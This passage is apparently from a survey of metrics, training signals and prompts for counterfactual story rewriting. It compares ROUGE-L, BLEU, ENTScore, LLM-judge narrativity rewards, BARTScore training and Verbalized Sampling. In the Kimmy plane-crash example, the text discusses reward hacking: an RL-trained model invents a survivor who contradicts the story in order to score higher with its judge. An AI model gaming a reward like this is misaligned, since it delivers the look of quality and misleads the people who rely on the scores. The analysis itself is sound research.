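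A model trained on the human rewrites copied the old ending unchanged, including the classrooms. The copy and the reference have 20 words each and share 18 in the same order, so the copy's ROUGE-L is 0.90. Hao and colleagues' own model wrote that the pair went to the woods and searched for clues, and kept the rest of the ending. This ending is valid, but only 15 of its 19 words match the reference in order, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 15 / (19 + 20), or 0.77. BLEU also ranks the copy higher.

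The same thing happens on average. When Hao and colleagues aligned old endings with human rewrites, they found that people had changed about one word for every four they kept. The ROUGE-L between human rewrites and old endings was 0.79, so a program that always copied the old ending would score roughly 0.79 against a human reference. If a second person also changed a fifth of the words, but chose them independently and never picked the same replacement, that person's ending would match the reference on only about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the words. The 2019 figure for people, 68.6, is close to this.

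An unchanged copy of the original story differs from the reference rewrite only where the reference's writer made changes, while a new rewrite differs in those places and also wherever its own writer changed something else. The copy therefore scores higher on word overlap, and its advantage grows with the number of good ways to rewrite the story.

The models copied the old endings. Hao and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 0.90 between the old endings and those from the model trained on human rewrites, compared with 0.79 for people. *Back to the Future* (2020) reports that the variant trained to reproduce old endings repeated them word for word in 84% of cases. Its BLEU score was 75.9, compared with 64.9 for people.

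### Subtracting the old ending

Researchers had already met this problem in text simplification, where the output should also resemble the input. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018) cites an earlier argument that BLEU gives high scores to sentences close or identical to the input. A metric called iBLEU addresses this by subtracting a penalty for similarity to the input, and *A Constrained Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Model for Sentence Simplification* (2017) uses it for this reason.

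Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, apply the same idea to TimeTravel. For any similarity metric M, they define

Δ = M(output, human rewrite) − M(output, old ending).

In the scavenger hunt, the copy gets 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. The ending in the woods is equally similar to both texts, so it gets 0.77 − 0.77 = 0, and the valid ending now ranks first. But an ending that shares no words with either text also gets 0. Girard and Piccardi recognise that Δ can miss outputs that are far from both texts, so they also report M(output, human rewrite) + Δ. This sum ranks the copy first again, with 0.80 against 0.77 for the ending in the woods.

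A rough calculation using the average ROUGE-L figures from 2019 and from Hao and colleagues gives people a Δ of 0.69 − 0.79 = −0.10 and a copying program 0.79 − 1 = −0.21. On the combined score, people get 0.59 and the copying program 0.58. A negative Δ is not in itself a sign of failure, since people would have one too. Subtraction reduces the advantage of copying, but the score still doesn't measure whether the ending fits the changed event.

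### Adding a learned check for fit

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) built a separate score for fit, ENTScore, in *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyze text rather than generate it, to classify whether an ending follows from the start of a story. The training examples come from TimeTravel and need no further labelling. Each story gives two matching pairs, the old event with the old ending and the changed event with the rewritten ending. Swapping the endings gives two mismatched pairs. The 28,363 stories used, from a larger version of the training set, gave 113,452 examples. ENTScore is the probability that the ending fits the changed event, and it can be computed without a reference text for the story being scored.

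The labels from the swapped pairs are rough. In the Limerick story, the classifier has to reject the old ending and accept the same ending with "However" in front of it. A rewritten ending may also fit the original event. On test stories, the larger version of the classifier reached an F1 score of 81.6 out of 100, a measure that combines precision and recall.

An ending can fit the changed event and still discard the old plot, so Chen and colleagues combined ENTScore with BLEU, which they used to measure how little the ending had changed. They took the harmonic mean,

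2 × BLEU × ENTScore / (BLEU + ENTScore),

which is low whenever either part is low. The table includes EDUCAT, their own rewriting method, and DELOREAN, the method from *Back to the Future*. The other models are medium-sized versions of GPT-2.

| Source of the endings | BLEU | ENTScore | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.8 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Trained on human rewrites | 76.4 | 35.1 | 48.1 |
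| EDUCAT | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| DELOREAN | 23.9 | 51.4 | 32.6 |
| Trained to reproduce old endings | 76.4 | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| No further training | 1.4 | 54.2 | 2.7 |

Human rewrites again score highest, by a wide margin. The harmonic mean affects the ranking, because an ordinary average would put the variant that mostly copies at 47.2, ahead of EDUCAT at 38.2 and DELOREAN at 37.6.

EDUCAT edits the old ending a token at a time and needs no training on rewrites. For each token, it compares GPT-2's probability for that token after the original event with the probability after the changed event. "Classroom" is much more likely after a hunt at school than after a hunt in the woods, so it is a good candidate for editing. At each of 100 steps, the program proposes replacing, deleting or inserting a token. It accepts or rejects the edit partly at random, favouring endings that are fluent and more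 probable after the changed event than after the original one.

Three graduate students rated endings for 100 test stories. Chen and colleagues compared the metrics with the students' ratings for coherence, meaning how well an ending follows from the premise and the changed event. The correlation was 0.26 for BLEU, 0.33 for BERTScore, 0.47 for ENTScore and 0.50 for the harmonic mean, which accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

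BLEU's correlation is positive here, but in 2019 it was −0.18 on a very similar question. The mix of endings probably explains the difference. The 2019 test included two variants that copied heavily, so endings with high BLEU often failed to reflect the change in the story. The students compared EDUCAT's endings with those from DELOREAN, a simpler editing method and people. If the correlations were computed on those endings, the human-written ones had both the highest BLEU and the best coherence, and there were no heavily copied endings to lower the correlation. The correlation between a metric and human ratings depends on which outputs are tested, and even its sign can change.

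ENTScore rates DELOREAN far above EDUCAT, but the students found EDUCAT's endings more coherent in 45% of comparisons and DELOREAN's in 23%. Chen and colleagues suggest that ENTScore's classifier responds mainly to the changed event and gives too little weight to the premise. The harmonic mean ranks EDUCAT higher, as the students did, but only because EDUCAT's lead in BLEU outweighs DELOREAN's lead in ENTScore.

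Ratings of existing endings don't show what happens when a model or search procedure tries to raise the score, because doing so produces new endings. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they used a smaller version of ENTScore to guide EDUCAT's edits. The large version's score rose from 32.3 to 42.0 and the harmonic mean from 37.3 to 42.8, while BLEU hardly changed. But both versions were trained on the same examples, so they probably make many of the same errors. Chen and colleagues report no human ratings of the new endings, so the rise could reflect better stories or edits that exploit the classifier's errors.

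## Controlled comparisons of training signals on story rewriting

The fairest way to compare training signals is to use the same models and stories, and judge the results by a measure not used in training. Liu and colleagues come closest to this for counterfactual rewriting. On three small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B), they compared prompting with examples, supervised fine-tuning on human rewrites, and reinforcement learning with several rewards. A separate LLM judge rated the results on the 1,871 TimeTravel test stories. Rewarding endings for their narrative structure gave the best ratings for all three models. But on Llama, where they tested the most rewards, four of six reinforcement learning runs were rated lower than the untrained model.

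### Scoring a story by its structure

The reward that worked best comes from literary theory. Tzvetan Todorov, who coined the French word for narratology, held that narratives are built from five kinds of stage: an equilibrium, a disruption, a recognition of the disruption, an attempt to resolve it, and a new equilibrium. Later theorists treated being a narrative as a matter of degree. Liu and colleagues combine the two ideas in a score called narrativity. A text with no disruption scores 1. For any other text, s is the number of kinds of stage that a reader can find in it, and

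narrativity = min(s + 1, 5).

A story needs only four stages for full marks, so it can start in the middle of the action or end on a cliffhanger. One of their examples opens with a burst kitchen pipe (disruption). The narrator sees the water nearing the carpet (recognition) and tightens the main valve (attempt), and within an hour the house is dry (new equilibrium). The story scores 5 even though it never shows the kitchen before the leak.

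A text can be a story without being a good rewrite, so Liu and colleagues also define three criteria. Raters give the ending a 3 for each criterion it meets, a 1 for each it doesn't and a 2 if they are unsure.

- **Logical:** nothing in the text contradicts anything else in it.
- **Rational:** the events are connected by cause or context, and the whole text makes sense as stages of one story.
- **Complete:** the rewrite has all the key stages of the original, even if different events fill them.

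An ending's overall score is the lowest of its three ratings, because Liu and colleagues consider a story that fails one criterion undesirable however well it does on the others. An ending rated 3, 3 and 1 therefore scores 1, although its average rating is 2.33. A model's score is the average of these scores over all the test stories. If the judge never used the middle rating, a model score of 2.08 would mean 54% of endings passed all three criteria, and 2.81 would mean 91%.

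The other half of the task is to keep whatever the change does not affect, and none of the criteria covers this. Completeness requires the same kinds of stage, but every event in those stages can be new.

### What three readers agreed on

Liu and colleagues chose judges by comparing them with human ratings. For these ratings, they had the three untrained models rewrite 3,000 stories and picked the 50 stories for which the models' endings differed most. Adding the human rewrites gave four endings per story, or 200 in total. Three of the paper's authors tagged the stages in each text and rated it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

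Liu and colleagues then correlated each annotator's ratings with the median of the other two. The average correlation was 0.48 for narrativity, 0.46 for Rational, 0.40 for Complete and 0.24 for Logical. The correlation for Logical is low partly because few endings failed. Annotators agreed on logic about 80% of the time, but they would often agree by chance because most endings got a 3. They also had different standards, since one found 27% of the endings illogical and another 4.5%.

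Many of the disagreements arose because annotators read the same words in different but reasonable ways. In one ending, Evan goes to a store to buy a bicycle, finds that he has forgotten his money and looks around for something else he can afford. One annotator saw a contradiction, because a person without money can't afford anything. Another assumed that Evan had forgotten the large sum for the bicycle but still had his everyday cash.

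All three annotators gave the human endings the highest average minimum. They were also authors who knew the theory and had a stake in the criteria working, so outside readers might agree with one another less.

### One judge for testing and two for training

Liu and colleagues compared the ratings of three judge models with the annotators' median ratings. Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 across the four measures. M-Prometheus 14B, an open-weight model built for evaluation, averaged 0.30. Selene 1 Mini, a smaller model of the same type, had a higher correlation than M-Prometheus on narrativity (0.39 against 0.32), but its logic ratings had almost no correlation with the annotators' (−0.05).

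The annotators' own average was 0.40, so Gemini is about as close to the panel as a typical member is. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the median of three people is a steadier target than the median of two.

Training used the open-weight judges. Selene scored narrativity, and Prometheus gave an overall rating from one prompt covering all three criteria. Gemini was kept for the final test, so a model that learns to exploit Selene's errors gains nothing there unless Gemini makes the same errors.

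However, Gemini has a bias of its own, in favor of human endings. On the 200 annotated endings, its average minimum for each untrained model was within 0.07 of the annotators' average, but for the human endings it gave 2.72 and the annotators gave 2.28. The test score for human endings may therefore be too high, which would exaggerate the gap between people and models. None of the 200 endings came from a trained model, so they also don't show whether Gemini still agrees with people about text from a model trained to score well with another judge.

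### The training loop

For each story, the model writes 16 endings, the judge scores each one, and GRPO uses the scores to update only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. The judge returns a score without reasons. Asking for reasons improved its agreement with people but cost too much to do for every ending.

Endings more than three times as long as the original incur a penalty, so that the model cannot raise its score just by writing more. Training stops once the average reward has stayed within 0.1 of the maximum for 200 steps. By then almost every ending gets full marks from the judge, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from.

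The loop needs no human endings, so it could use the part of TimeTravel that has changed events but no rewrites. Supervised fine-tuning used the part with human rewrites. For the few-shot version, Liu and colleagues put three human rewrites in the prompt, chosen to include large, medium and small changes to the original ending. Each training run took 30 minutes to four hours on one GPU.

### The best-rated endings had the least overlap

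The table gives the average minimum for each model, as rated by Gemini, and Llama's BLEU-4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training signal | Llama | Qwen | Olmo | Llama's BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2.08 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 0.34 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.21 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning on human rewrites | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.21 | 0.81 |
| Overall rating from Prometheus | 2.40 | 2.02 | 2.33 | 0.18 |
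| Narrativity score from Selene | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.43 | 0.09 |
| People | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | |

Examples in the prompt helped Llama and Qwen a little, and fine-tuning helped them more, but neither changed Olmo's performance.

Fine-tuning achieved so little for Olmo because it lowered the model's logic score from 2.76 to 2.30, even as it raised completeness from 2.40 to 2.91, almost the human level of 2.93. Llama showed the same pattern. Copying the old ending would produce this pattern, since an unchanged ending keeps every stage of the old story but often contradicts the new event.

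Training on narrativity improved all three criteria for Llama and Olmo. Qwen's scores for being logical and rational rose, but its completeness score fell from 2.76 to 2.71. Llama's largest gain was on the Rational criterion, from 2.39 to 2.86, although the reward only measured whether the stages were present. Perhaps a judge can't easily identify an attempt to resolve a disruption unless the events are connected.

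BLEU would have ranked these versions very differently. Llama's score fell from 0.81 after fine-tuning to 0.09 after training on narrativity, and Qwen's and Olmo's fell below 0.005. Their endings shared almost no four-word sequences with any of the human rewrites.

The advantage over fine-tuning is statistically significant for all three models, but the test only accounts for variation between stories, not between training runs with different random seeds. Besides the training signal, the two methods differed in their data, stopping rules and learning rates.

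Judge-based training did not always beat imitation. Qwen scored 2.02 when trained with the overall rating as its reward, compared with 2.32 after fine-tuning.

As a check on Gemini, another author compared endings for 50 stories from two versions of Llama, one fine-tuned on human rewrites and one trained on narrativity. Without knowing which version had written which ending, this reader preferred the one from the narrativity-trained version in 36 of the 50 pairs (72%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 83%, and it accounts only for the choice of stories, not for differences between readers. The fine-tuned version often copies the old ending, so someone who knew the study could probably have guessed which was which.

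For those 50 stories, Gemini gave the fine-tuned model a higher narrativity score (4.82 against 4.58) but a lower minimum (2.22 against 2.48). The reader's preference therefore agreed with the three criteria rather than with the score that the training rewarded.

### Rewards that left Llama worse off

The additional Llama runs are a cleaner comparison because they use the same training method with different scores. All the ratings below come from Gemini.

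| Reward | Source of the score | Logical | Rational | Complete | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| Narrativity | Selene | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Narrativity | Prometheus | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 2.06 |
| Overall, 3-point scale | Prometheus | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Overall, 3-point scale | Selene | 1.82 | 2.08 | 2.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall, 5-point scale | Prometheus | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
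| ROUGE-L | Human rewrite | 2.01 | 2.21 | 2.94 | 1.95 |

With ROUGE-L as the reward, Llama's rewrites had the highest overlap with the references of any version (0.86) but were less logical than the fine-tuned model's. Poor logic was therefore not specific to fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning on a reference-based score also produced it.

The reward itself encourages copying. Suppose 25% of crowdworkers would keep a certain word and the other 75% would split evenly among five replacements. Each replacement then has a 15% chance of matching a given reference text, while the original word has a 25% chance. A model that maximises expected overlap therefore keeps the original word, even though most crowdworkers would replace it.

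Selene produced both the best and the worst result in the table. Training on its narrativity score raised Llama to 2.55, while training on its overall rating lowered it to 1.76. Prometheus showed the reverse, with 2.06 from narrativity and 2.40 from the overall rating. The outcome therefore depended on the combination of judge and question.

Liu and colleagues could not have predicted this from how well each judge's overall ratings agreed with people's. When they added each judge to the panel as a fourth rater, chance-corrected agreement was 0.20 with Selene and 0.21 with Prometheus. The figures for individual criteria were more informative. Selene's logic ratings were unrelated to the annotators', and logic is the criterion on which Llama lost the most when trained on Selene's overall rating.

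The run with the 5-point scale shows why the minimum matters. Its endings scored higher than people's on the Logical (2.92 vs. 2.88) and Rational (2.94 vs. 2.93) criteria, but many dropped a stage of the original story. Its three scores average 2.64, better than the untrained model's 2.55, but its minimum is slightly worse than the untrained model's.

### A survivor who should not exist

In one test story, Kimmy's plane has just landed in Paris. She and her classmates are excited, and they visit museums, churches and shops. In the changed version, the plane crashes over the ocean and everyone on board dies. The table paraphrases the endings from a crowdworker and from the versions of Llama, with Gemini's ratings.

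| Source | Ending | Minimum | Narrativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | Kimmy had only wanted to see the museums and churches, and her parents plan her funeral. | 3 | 5 |
| Untrained | The class never reaches Paris. The plane crashes and nobody survives. | 1 | 3 |
| Three examples in the prompt | Kimmy's plane crashes and kills her. | 1 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on human rewrites | They can't wait to see the museums, they go shopping, and Kimmy is very excited. | 1 | 1 |
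| Overall rating from Prometheus | The wreckage turns up on the ocean floor, a reminder of the deaths. | 3 | 4 |
| Narrativity score from Selene | Kimmy clings to debris as the only survivor and returns home a changed person. | 1 | 5 |

The fine-tuned model and fine-tuned Olmo both copied the old ending word for word. The crowdworker reused some of its words to describe museums that Kimmy never got to see.

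The paper's main text attributes the wreckage ending to the model trained on narrativity. Its appendix, which lists the outputs in full, attributes that ending to the model trained on the overall rating and the survivor ending to the narrativity model. The appendix is probably right, because it has a separate ending for each model. In that case, the model with the best average score contradicted the changed event in the paper's showcase example.

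The contradiction may well come from the reward. If everyone dies in the second sentence, nobody is left to attempt a recovery, whereas a survivor provides both the attempt and the new equilibrium. Gemini rated the survivor ending 5 for narrativity and the wreckage ending 4, so the contradictory ending scored higher. In the story by Qwen, which was trained on the same reward, Kimmy also comes back to life and goes to Paris. In Olmo's story, the world mourns instead. On average, Llama's logic was no worse after this training than before, so the problem can't be typical, but it is a clear example of how reward hacking could start.

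### Training directly on a similarity score

Girard and Piccardi start from a similar complaint, that conventional fine-tuning misses the small changes a rewrite needs. Their solution keeps the reference text and changes how training uses it. They train BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, to raise its BARTScore, which measures how probable one text is for a second, fixed copy of BART that has just read another text. If x is the model's ending and h is the human rewrite, with T tokens, then

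BARTScore(x, h) = (1/T) × Σ log p(h_t | x, earlier tokens of h).

The score is negative, and values nearer zero are better. It can give credit for similar meaning in different words, which BLEU and ROUGE-L cannot.

Training on such a score is awkward because a model must choose each token before the text can be scored. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the score doesn't change or show which way to adjust the weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling whole endings and comparing their scores. Girard and Piccardi instead pass on a blend of all the possible tokens during training, without choosing one.

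Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The blend, or soft token, is the average embedding weighted by the probabilities:

e_t = Σ p_t(v) × E(v), summed over every token v.

Suppose that "classroom" has probability 0.7 and the embedding (1, 0), while "tree" has probability 0.3 and the embedding (0, 1). The soft token is (0.7, 0.3). If the probabilities shift to 0.69 and 0.31, the soft token becomes (0.69, 0.31), and BARTScore changes slightly too. Backpropagation can trace that change through the scoring model to the weights of the model being trained, showing which tokens would raise the score at each position. Training also adds random noise to the probabilities so that the model explores more alternatives.

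The drawback is that soft tokens don't correspond to real words. During training, BARTScore therefore rates unreadable blends of words, but the finished model has to write real text.

They tested three objectives: similarity to the human rewrite, the delta score (Δ), which is that similarity minus similarity to the old ending, and the sum of these two scores. Their baseline was contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which trains a model to give the human rewrite a higher probability than the old ending. The table shows ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

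| Training objective | Similarity to human rewrite | Similarity to old ending | Similarity to rewrite + Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 76.5 | 45.3 |
| BARTScore with the rewrite | 61.5 | 76.9 | 46.1 |
| Δ | 60.6 | 75.0 | 46.2 |
| BARTScore with the rewrite + Δ | 61.2 | 76.3 | 46.1 |
| CPO, best setting on the last column | 59.5 | 72.7 | 46.3 |

Training on BARTScore raised ROUGE-L from 60.9 to 61.5 and BLEU from 34.5 to 35.5. BARTScore itself rose from −1.710 to −1.683, which makes each token of the human rewrite about 2.7% more probable on average. These gains are statistically significant but very small. Training never used ROUGE-L or BLEU, so their rise shows that the model did more than exploit quirks of BARTScore. The CPO setting in the table slightly outperformed all three new objectives on the combined score and on BARTScore, BLEU and ROUGE-L individually.

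Neither people nor an LLM judge rated the endings, so it is unclear whether they fit the changed events any better. Their similarity to the old endings hardly changed, except with Δ alone and with CPO. When Girard and Piccardi withheld the old ending from the model's input, ROUGE-L after supervised fine-tuning dropped from 60.9 to about 25. Most of the original score evidently came from having the old ending to reuse.

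One of their examples shows what ROUGE-L can miss. In the original story, Julie plays in a soccer match, receives the ball from Ashley and scores the winning goal. In the changed version, she watches from the stands. The model trained on the combined objective has Ashley score while Julie cheers, and its ending gets a ROUGE-L of 62.7. GPT-4o, given a similar story as an example, has Ashley pass "her" the ball, apparently meaning Julie, whose shot goes wide, and the match ends in a tie. This ending has a spectator playing in the match and changes the result for no reason, yet it scores higher on both ROUGE-L (66.7) and BARTScore.

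GPT-4o scored only 46.9 on ROUGE-L without an example. Girard and Piccardi take such results as a sign that a very small model can compete with much larger ones, but the results show this only for predicting a crowdworker's wording. GPT-4o's endings were also less similar to the old ones (54.9), so part of its low score may reflect freer rewriting.

### Why both studies can report success

Chen and colleagues describe counterfactual rewriting as a trade-off, because a model can easily write a coherent ending for a new event, but it is harder to do so with few changes. The two studies compared here measure different sides of this trade-off: Liu and colleagues score coherence and ignore how much of the old text survives, while Girard and Piccardi score closeness to a human rewrite that keeps most of the old text. Each method trains on a signal close to its own test measure and improves on that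 measure.

Each result might look like a failure by the other study's standard. Liu and colleagues' best version of Llama has a ROUGE-L of 0.30, down from 0.50 before training. That score isn't directly comparable with Girard and Piccardi's figures, because Liu and colleagues compare each output with the nearest of three human rewrites, while Girard and Piccardi treat each rewrite separately. The direction of change within each study is still clear enough.

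The same distinction helps explain a result that seems to contradict the failed ROUGE-L run. *Improving Counterfactual Story Rewriting with Policy-Gradient Approaches* reports that reinforcement learning produced better rewrites than conventional training, using a reward for both adherence to the human rewrite and semantic coherence. The coherence reward could have discouraged plain copying. The two results also conflict only if both studies define a better rewrite the same way. Measured by overlap, Liu and colleagues' ROUGE-L run did improve on fine-tuning.

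The coherence criteria don't measure how much of the original story a rewrite keeps. In one story, Max and May play darts in a tavern, and May wins. In the changed version, they don't play because they are not competitive. The crowdworker has them play pool instead, and May wins, but neither of them cares. In the rewrite from Qwen trained on narrativity, they debate chess, Max wins, May vows to train, and they promise each other a rematch. Gemini gave this ending full marks on every criterion, although it reverses the winner for no reason and makes two uncompetitive people sound very competitive. A measure of what the rewrite kept would have caught the reversed winner, but Gemini should have caught that the characters had become competitive under the existing criteria.

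Liu and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on endings of about three sentences, and the narrativity reward may depend on the endings being this short. A missing stage is a defect in a three-sentence ending, so counting stages separates weak endings from strong ones. But almost any novel, good or bad, contains a disruption, an attempt to resolve it and a new equilibrium somewhere. If the models wrote novels, nearly every output would get full marks, and GRPO would have little to learn from.

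## Signals placed in the prompt

If a better prompt leads to better endings, the model was already able to write them, since its weights have not changed. It may not keep writing them without the prompt.

A prompt for Ana's story might contain a layout showing which events depend on which, or a request for several endings with probabilities, in addition to example rewrites and comments on a draft.

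### Example rewrites

An example can show things that are hard to put into an instruction, such as how much of the old ending to keep. But it doesn't indicate which of its features matter. If every example ends happily or is three short sentences long, the model may copy that in the new ending even when the task doesn't call for it.

Girard and Piccardi tested prompt examples on TimeTravel with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now out of date. The prompt contained no example, a random one, the same one for every story, or one retrieved to suit the story. The table gives ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. The similarity to the old ending is derived from their published scores.

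| Example | GPT-4o: human rewrite | GPT-4o: old ending | Gemini: human rewrite | Gemini: old ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 54.9 | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| Random | 41.4 | 45.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Fixed | 28.4 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| Retrieved | 42.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.5 |

Examples in the prompt led Gemini to keep more of the old ending and GPT-4o to keep less. Similarity to the human rewrite also rose for Gemini and fell for GPT-4o, so these scores don't show which endings were better. With the fixed example, GPT-4o added a tied score and a pounding heart to Julie's soccer match and ran out of space before anyone scored.

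Examples don't guarantee that a model attempts the task. When Liu and colleagues put three human rewrites in the prompt, Olmo's response to the plane crash story was that no alternative ending was possible.

The choice of examples also matters. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) compared choosing the examples most similar to a question with choosing examples that balanced similarity and variety. With four examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified film reviews slightly better using the most similar ones (94.1% against 92.8%). The balanced selection was better for turning geography questions into database queries (71.1% against 62.8%).

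Xiao and colleagues found that putting one random example in the prompt raised accuracy on a reading comprehension test from 42.3% to 68.6%. Answers had to match exactly, and they think the example mainly taught the model the format. All their tasks have checkable answers, so the results are weak evidence about which examples would help with fiction. For more open tasks, *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) cites earlier work that used varied examples to get more varied sentences about everyday situations.

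### A story written as a program

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *The Magic of IF*, presented counterfactual rewriting as an unfinished computer program. Their models are obsolete, but they varied the prompt unusually carefully. The core of the program looks like this:

```
def main():
    premise()
    if hypothesis_1():
        ending_1()
    elif hypothesis_2():
        ending_2()
```

For Ana's story, the first hypothesis is that she wants her daughter's ears pierced, and the second is that she dislikes the idea. Each event has its own function, with the event's text in a comment. The model fills in the last function, which is for the new ending.

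They gave this prompt to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code and text, and to text-davinci-002, a descendant of Codex tuned to follow instructions. Without any examples, the models got the following BLEU-4 scores on the TimeTravel test stories.

| Model | Ordinary text prompt | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 49.0 | 40.4 |

The code prompt helped the code model and hurt the other one. Adding one example raised Codex to 74.3 and text-davinci-002 to 53.5.

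Annotators also compared 100 endings from Codex with those from text-davinci-002. For coherence, they preferred Codex in 36.5% of cases and text-davinci-002 in 24%. For preserving the old ending, they preferred Codex in 47.5% of cases and text-davinci-002 in 13%. Codex's main advantage was therefore that it changed less of the old ending. The annotators did not compare Codex's endings under the two prompts, so only the overlap scores isolate the effect of the code.

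To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Liu, Yin and colleagues changed them one at a time.

| Code prompt given to Codex | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 |
| No written instruction | 55.4 |
| Meaningless function names | 65.4 |
| Events in sequence, without if-branches | 43.4 |
| Meaningless names and events in the wrong positions | 16.0 |
| Events inside a class | 63.6 |
| Event text in print statements | 73.3 |
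| Event text as return values | 69.4 |
| Java instead of Python | 71.1 |
| C instead of Python | 71.9 |

Structure affected the score more than format did. Changing the format or programming language shifted the score by at most 6.5 points. Removing the branches lowered it by 23.4 points, and putting events in the wrong positions lowered it by 49.4 points compared with the version that only had meaningless names.

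Liu, Yin and colleagues see this as evidence of causal reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the branches identify the last function as an alternative to the old ending. With the events in the wrong positions, Codex may not have been able to tell what it was supposed to write. BLEU also rewards copying, so Codex's score of 73.3 for print statements doesn't mean it did better than people, who scored 65.1 in the 2019 tests.

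GPT-4 scored 38.5 on a sample of 100 stories, against 68.4 for Codex. Its endings were coherent but added detail and kept little of the original. GPT-4 received the ordinary text prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether code prompts would help newer models.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A model that keeps returning the same story may be able to write many others. Zhang and colleagues designed Verbalized Sampling to elicit them. A standing instruction tells the model to give five possible responses, each in its own tags with a text and a numeric probability, and to "sample at random" either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. The user's request is still an ordinary one, such as "Write a short story about a bear."

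Their explanation is that a model with collapsed outputs still gives its most typical reply to each prompt, but that reply depends on what the prompt asks for. When asked for a joke, the model typically gives one familiar joke, whereas a request for a distribution of jokes typically produces a varied set.

The probabilities can't be literal for stories, because any particular 50-token ending already has a probability far below the 0.10 limit. The limit probably works as a request for unusual ideas. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits produced more varied writing.

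Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. They measured variety as the distance between the responses' embeddings. The method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time.

In one example, each story had to begin with "Without a goodbye". Ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized Sampling produced one about a friend's email, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

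People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list alone accounts for 93% of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, which suggests that asking for probabilities made a difference there.

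The basic method somewhat lowered the quality of answers, as rated by an LLM judge, though less for larger models. Versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests improved quality for the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

Later comparisons are less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared it with a prompt that asks for a list of all possible answers. They added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the best possible total. On 92 open-ended questions, with 50 answers to each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain list and 7.3% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B scored 10.0% and 9.1%.

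Zhang, Xin and Zhong found a larger reversal with GPT-5-mini. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety, 20 responses per question contained an average of 15.3 distinct answers with ordinary prompting and 9.8 with Verbalized Sampling. Verbalized Sampling uses the same prompt for each call, so separate calls may return similar sets of answers. With Qwen3-4B, both methods averaged about 11.0 distinct answers.

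Asking for a list of answers can also make them worse and shorter. Across the 18 models that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested, asking for all answers at once roughly doubled the number of distinct answers out of 50, from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality, as scored by a reward model, fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers later in a list also tended to be worse. On another set of questions, answers became about two-thirds shorter. This may not affect a three-sentence ending much, but a model is more likely to reduce a long story to a summary.

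### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two options so that the first would come up 70% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it chose the first option every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

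The error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always choosing the first option gives an error of 0.30. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for ordinary sampling, 0.50 with examples in the prompt and 0.47 with feedback. Describing the distribution reduced the average to 0.03.

The prompt stated the target and the model could repeat it, so that last figure is not very impressive. A survey experiment set a harder task. For 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o either answered as 100 simulated respondents, one call at a time, or estimated the whole distribution directly. The error against real survey results was 0.46 for the simulated respondents and 0.22 for the direct estimates.

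Tests in other areas gave similar results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), one request for a distribution produced 35 travel destinations, while 300 requests for a single destination produced only two different ones. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on cognitive experiments, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distributions were closer to human answers than its sampled ones. On text experiments, the median divergence was 0.11 for stated distributions and 0.29 for sampled ones. The sampled distributions used only ten runs per question, which probably exaggerates the gap.

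These experiments mostly concern short answers, and Jang and colleagues leave long-form writing to future work. A survey researcher can use a list of percentages directly, but someone who wants varied stories still needs the model to write each one well.

### Telling each answer how to differ

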